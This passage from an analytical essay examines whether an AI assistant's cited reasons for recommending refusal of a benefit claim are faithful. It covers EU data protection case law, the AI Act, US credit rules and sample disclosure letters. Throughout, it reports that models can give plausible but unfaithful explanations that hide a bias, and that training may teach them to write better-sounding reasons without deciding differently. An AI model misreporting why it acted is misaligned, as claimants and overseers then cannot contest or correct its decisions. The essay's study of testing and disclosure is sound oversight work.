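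His argument is a good reply to anyone who demands complete transparency, but it doesn't follow that the same evidence should be enough from a person and from a model. In their 2023 article, Babic and Cohen defend a higher standard for algorithms. They argue that requiring judges to report their true motives would be unfair, because judges may be unable to know them, whereas developers can build algorithms whose reasons are available. The claim about developers is true of a model with three rules but much less true of a large language model, as Babic and Cohen acknowledge in a later article.

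Wasserman Rozen and colleagues emphasise how giving reasons affects the person who must give them. An official who expects others to read her reasons wants to avoid criticism and sanctions. By stating a reason, she also commits herself to deciding similar cases in the same way. The duty to give reasons may therefore improve her decisions even if she is wrong about her own motives. These concerns don't affect a model when it processes a file. Developers can reward the model for better explanations during training, but it may learn to write them without deciding any differently.

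The ability to sanction someone is a relevant difference between people and AI assistants, but not a decisive one. Jurors usually give no reasons for their verdicts. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think the law can tolerate this partly because other things constrain jurors, such as having to deliberate and reach a unanimous verdict. An office could similarly constrain an assistant whose reasons it can't obtain. It could test the assistant regularly, withdraw it if it fails, and discipline managers who ignore the results.

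Being able to question a caseworker is only a small advantage, because the assistant can also answer follow-up questions, and either may give a plausible answer that is wrong. The office can run matched pairs on the assistant because each run starts without any memory of the others, whereas a caseworker would recognise the file the second time. Since only the assistant can be tested this way, it is fair to demand this evidence for the assistant alone. The test is also more useful there, because the assistant's bias can affect every file in the office, while a caseworker's dislike of missed appointments affects only her own files.

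The caseworker who reviews the recommendation may have read the same note, and it may influence her without her knowing. Asking her whether it did would be of limited use, so the office would do better to hide both the note and the recommendation until she has made her own decision.

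## How the use of such evidence should be disclosed

If the caseworker sees the recommendation before she decides, the office has to work out what to tell the claimant about it. A letter could give the rule, the 90% figure and the past claims as the reasons for the recommendation, but this would be false if the appointment note had changed the recommendation. Some laws limit what an organisation can say in such a letter.

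### Data protection law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading case on what this phrase means.

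A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information did not match the assessment the operator had relied on.

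The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, so an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes presumably wouldn't be either.

This comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. A citation would be enough only if the system had actually applied the cited rule. A confidence figure alone would not meet the requirement, since an Austrian court had already found that CK could not understand from her score and the remark about equal weighting how the company had assessed her. Past claims could illustrate an explanation but not replace one.

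The Court of Justice also suggested a practical way to comply. For profiling like CK's, a national court could accept information about how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. Matched pairs provide this information for a language model. But each pair tests only one fact, and the claimant's file contains many, so the office would have to decide which facts to vary. It might miss two that affect the result only in combination.

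CK also wanted to check whether the explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that she receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that the explanation could be tested against comparable cases. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A claimant may therefore have to rely on a judge to check whether the explanation is faithful.

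It is less clear whether these rules cover the refused claim, because they apply to decisions "based solely on automated processing" and a caseworker makes the final decision. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. By the same logic, the recommendation could count as an automated decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. None of this binds UK courts, which can interpret the UK's version of the GDPR differently.

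### The EU AI Act and its postponed dates

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, even when a person makes the decision. People who believe such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that uses the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, so the assistant would probably be one.

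In 2025, the Austrian social ministry told consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* that this right would apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since complicated that answer:

- **2 August 2026** remains the general date of application, and the new regulation did not amend or postpone Article 86.
- **2 December 2027** is the new date for the sections that define high-risk systems of this kind and set out most of the duties attached to them.
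- **2 August 2030** is the deadline for public authorities to comply if their systems were already in use before the 2027 date.

Article 86 therefore seems to be in force without yet covering any systems. A 2025 working paper from the Council of the European Union, which discusses the proposal rather than the final text, notes that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, but also that Article 86 "may already apply". If the office introduces the assistant before December 2027 and makes no significant change to its design, the claimant might have to wait until August 2030. Replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change.

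She may also not know that the office used an assistant. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists a separate duty to inform people about such systems, but that duty is in one of the postponed sections.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 should meet the standard from CK's case. BEUC wants them to cover the system's purpose, the data it used and how it reached the outcome, in enough detail for people to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. It also wants organisations to provide explanations without waiting for a request.

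BEUC's reading is plausible, but the wording of the two laws differs. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, and in the benefits example the decision is the caseworker's. If she checked the rule and refused the claim because of it, the office could give her reason and describe the assistant's role in one sentence. If she accepted the recommendation without checking the rule, the office probably could not describe the decision properly without saying what led to the recommendation.

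Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not apply where the GDPR already gives someone the right to an explanation. Joint guidelines from the European Commission and the EU's data protection regulators may settle some questions about how the two laws fit together. In June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the Commission and the regulators were still preparing them.

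### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. It does not cover benefit claims, but a bank could use a similar assistant. That assistant might recommend refusing a loan and cite the applicant's debts, even though the deciding factor was a note about a missed appointment with a loan officer.

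The official commentary to the regulation that implements the Act, as quoted by the trade association CDIA, requires the lender to "disclose the actual reasons for denial" even if their connection to creditworthiness is unclear. If the note tipped the recommendation toward refusal and the bank followed it for that reason, the bank would have to mention the missed appointment, however strange that looked. Citing only the debts would breach the rule, even if they were a good ground for refusal. This conflicts with Hadfield's suggestion that a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the data.

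A confidence figure would not be enough either, because under the regulation it has long been insufficient to say that someone failed to reach a qualifying score. Similar applications that the bank refused would show how it treated other people, but not why it refused this applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published two circulars on how this duty applies to AI. *Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders that they could use reasons from a standard checklist only if those reasons were specific and indicated the principal reasons for the refusal. When it issued this circular, it stressed that the duty remained even if a black-box model made the reasons hard to identify.

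The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The circulars only interpreted the law, so withdrawing them did not remove the duty to give reasons, but lenders now have less guidance on how that duty applies to AI.

Based on the wording of the three rules, the evidence would probably fare as follows, with a lending criterion in place of the eligibility rule in the credit example:

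| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Enough only if the system applied the rule | May be enough if the caseworker relied on the rule | Enough only if it gives the principal reasons |
| Confidence figure | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Similar cases | Useful as illustrations | Relevant if they shaped the decision | Not enough |
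| Unfaithful reason | Breach | Probably a breach if the caseworker just followed the recommendation | Breach |

### What current labels warn about

Chatbots often display a warning that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This warning is about accuracy. A caseworker who follows it will look up the cited rule, find that the rule supports the refusal and be satisfied, even if the rule had no influence on the recommendation.

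Some developers have also warned about faithfulness. When Anthropic began showing users Claude's reasoning in February 2025, it said that the text might not represent what was going on in the model, and that models often rely on factors they don't mention. OLMoTrace's developers give a similar warning about matching documents. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, hid its chain of thought and showed a summary written by a model. Labeling such a summary only as "reasoning" is misleading in two ways, because the summary can misrepresent the chain of thought, and the chain of thought can misrepresent what led to the answer.

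Regulators have so far concentrated on other disclosures. Under the European guidelines quoted in CK's case, organisations should find simple ways to explain the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. Article 13 of the AI Act, also postponed until December 2027 for systems like the assistant, requires developers to tell the organisations that use a high-risk system how accurate it is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. This information should help the office interpret the 90% figure. Neither text provides for a label showing whether a correct citation influenced the output.

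### Whether warnings change what people do

Experiments suggest that warnings can make people rely less on AI, but not necessarily when the AI is wrong. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had about 400 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

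In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three interventions, including a disclaimer, on 400 people who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The interventions reduced overreliance on bad advice but generally failed to improve people's judgment of when to follow advice.

One reason may be that a disclaimer is usually the same on every answer. If it lowers readers' trust in all answers equally, it can correct general overtrust, but it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To do that, a warning has to vary with the answer, as it did when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's confidence.

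These experiments measured whether people believed or followed an answer. A warning about faithfulness is meant instead to stop the claimant from drawing the wrong conclusion about why the assistant recommended refusal. The office could test whether a warning does this by giving different versions of its letter to a few hundred people and asking what they think led to the recommendation and what they would raise on appeal.

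### What an accurate disclosure contains

Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, which highlights random words, helps people make better decisions but leaves them with false beliefs about the model. A disclosure should prevent such beliefs. It can fail even if every sentence in it is true, because a reader who sees a rule directly below a recommendation will naturally assume that the rule led to the recommendation.

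The office can work out what to include by asking which mistakes a reader is likely to make:

| What to disclose | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of evidence | Caseworkers decided these past claims | Taking the assistant's own outputs for independent decisions |
| How someone or something produced it | The assistant added the citation after its recommendation | Assuming that the rule led to the recommendation |
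| What the office tested, and on whom | We checked 100 recommendations, 25 of them for people with a medical condition | Assuming that an average applies equally to everyone |
| What it does not show | The confidence figure says nothing about the reasons | Treating a reliable output as an explained one |
| How to contest the decision | Ask us to repeat the test on your file | Challenging the cited rule when something else made the difference |

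Results from one version of a model may not hold for the next, so the office should also record which version it tested and when. An adviser or a judge should be able to request that record, but the letter to the claimant should leave it out, since most claimants would have no use for it.

The caseworker also needs a disclosure, because she sees the evidence before the claimant does, but hers can be much shorter. "Rule found after the recommendation" is a better label than "Reason", and "80 of 100 correct" is better than "90% confident".

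### Two letters about the refused claim

Letter A, unlike Letter B, presents the proxy evidence as the reasons for the recommendation. For Letter B, suppose that the caseworker checked the rule and that software looked up the past claims after the assistant had answered.

| Line | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | We have refused your claim because our AI assistant found that you do not qualify. | We have refused your claim because your income is £40 above the limit in the eligibility rule. A caseworker checked this and made the decision. She had seen an AI assistant's recommendation to refuse. |
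| 2. Rule | The assistant recommended refusal because of the eligibility rule. | The assistant cited the same rule. It added the citation after its recommendation, and we do not know whether the rule influenced it. |
| 3. Confidence | It is 90% certain that this is correct. | The assistant reported 90% confidence. We checked 100 recommendations with that figure, and 80 were right. For people with a medical condition, 14 of 25 were right. |
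| 4. Past claims | It considered 20 similar claims, 17 of which we refused. | We have decided 600 similar claims and refused 330. The assistant did not see them when it made its recommendation. |
| 5. Missed appointment | (No mention.) | Your file says that you missed an appointment. This is not a ground for refusal. In a test on 200 past claims, the assistant recommended refusal for 67% when the file recorded a missed appointment and 48% when it recorded a kept one. We have not tested your file. |
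| 6. What you can do | You may appeal if you disagree. | You can ask us to repeat this test on your file. You can also ask for a new decision from a caseworker who has not seen the recommendation or the appointment note. If you have a medical condition, tell us, because you may be exempt from the limit. You can also appeal. |

On the first line, Letter B is better only if it is true. If the caseworker accepted the recommendation without looking at the rule, Letter A describes the decision more accurately, and the office itself has written an unfaithful explanation in Letter B. An office that adopts Letter B as its template therefore has to make sure caseworkers check the rule.

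The second line of Letter A makes an untested causal claim. The caseworker can confirm the rule's role in her own decision but not in the assistant's recommendation, and Letter B keeps the two separate. It still lets the claimant challenge the rule, and it also tells them that the recommendation may have had other grounds.

Letter A presents a confidence figure that the assistant generated as a statement about the claimant's own case. Letter B instead gives the office's record, including the much worse record for people with a medical condition. She can see from this that the recommendation deserves little weight if she has such a condition.

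The line about past claims in Letter A is false, because the assistant never considered them. The office could correct it by saying that it chose the 20 claims by having its software search for the word "refuse", but it would then have little reason to show them. Letter B instead gives the figure for all 600.

The fifth line matters most to the claimant, and nothing in Letter A would lead her to ask about it. It is also the most awkward line for the office, which would have to tell her that it uses an assistant with a known bias. Ideally, the office would fix the assistant before sending any such letters. It might instead treat disclosure as permission to keep using the biased assistant, even though telling people about an unfair influence doesn't make it fair.

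Both letters mention an appeal in the last line, but only Letter B helps her decide what grounds to appeal on. If she asks for the test, the office will find that the missed appointment made refusal much more likely. She can then argue that the recommendation was tainted, and the office will have to show that the caseworker would have refused the claim anyway.

### Whether anyone would read the longer letter

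Letter B is several times as long as Letter A, and people often ignore long notices. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped its privacy policy entirely. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study also rarely checked citations.

A claimant who has just lost money has more reason to read a letter about her benefits than a privacy policy, but she may be ill or upset, or may not read the language well. The office should put the decision, the missed appointment and her options on the first page, and move the confidence figure and the past claims to a second page or leave them out. It doesn't need to explain evidence to her that it doesn't rely on.

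The letter can also help people who never read it closely. If the office refuses 2,000 claims a year and 2% of the claimants take their letters to an advice centre, advisers will see 40 letters. One adviser who notices the fifth line could challenge the assistant on behalf of everyone. If the office sent Letter A instead, advisers would find nothing in it to prompt that challenge.

### Whether admitting ignorance breaks the law

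The second line of Letter B creates a legal problem. If the GDPR applies, the office has to explain what the system actually did, so "We do not know whether the rule influenced it" could be written evidence of a breach. A US lender that wrote the same about its only reason for refusing a loan would be in a similar position.

This gives organisations a bad incentive, because an office that sends Letter A may break the same law and is much less likely to get caught. In CK's case, the explanation drew suspicion because it suggested good credit when she had just failed a credit assessment. A language model that recommends refusal and cites a rule for refusal creates no such contradiction. Even with the contradiction in CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian decision in her favour and the Court of Justice's ruling.

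Giving a false reason would also breach the duty, and it would mislead the claimant. The office can instead have caseworkers decide without seeing the recommendation, or limit the assistant to extracting facts. If it wants to keep the recommendations, it can run matched pairs on the facts most likely to matter and report the results. If it can do none of these, it probably shouldn't use the assistant for decisions it has a legal duty to explain.

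The office can admit that it doesn't know part of the cause and still explain the rest. Once it has tested her file, it can write, "We do not know everything that led to the recommendation, but your missed appointment made refusal more likely." This causal explanation is incomplete, but it is closer to what the Court of Justice described than a correct citation to a rule that may have played no part.
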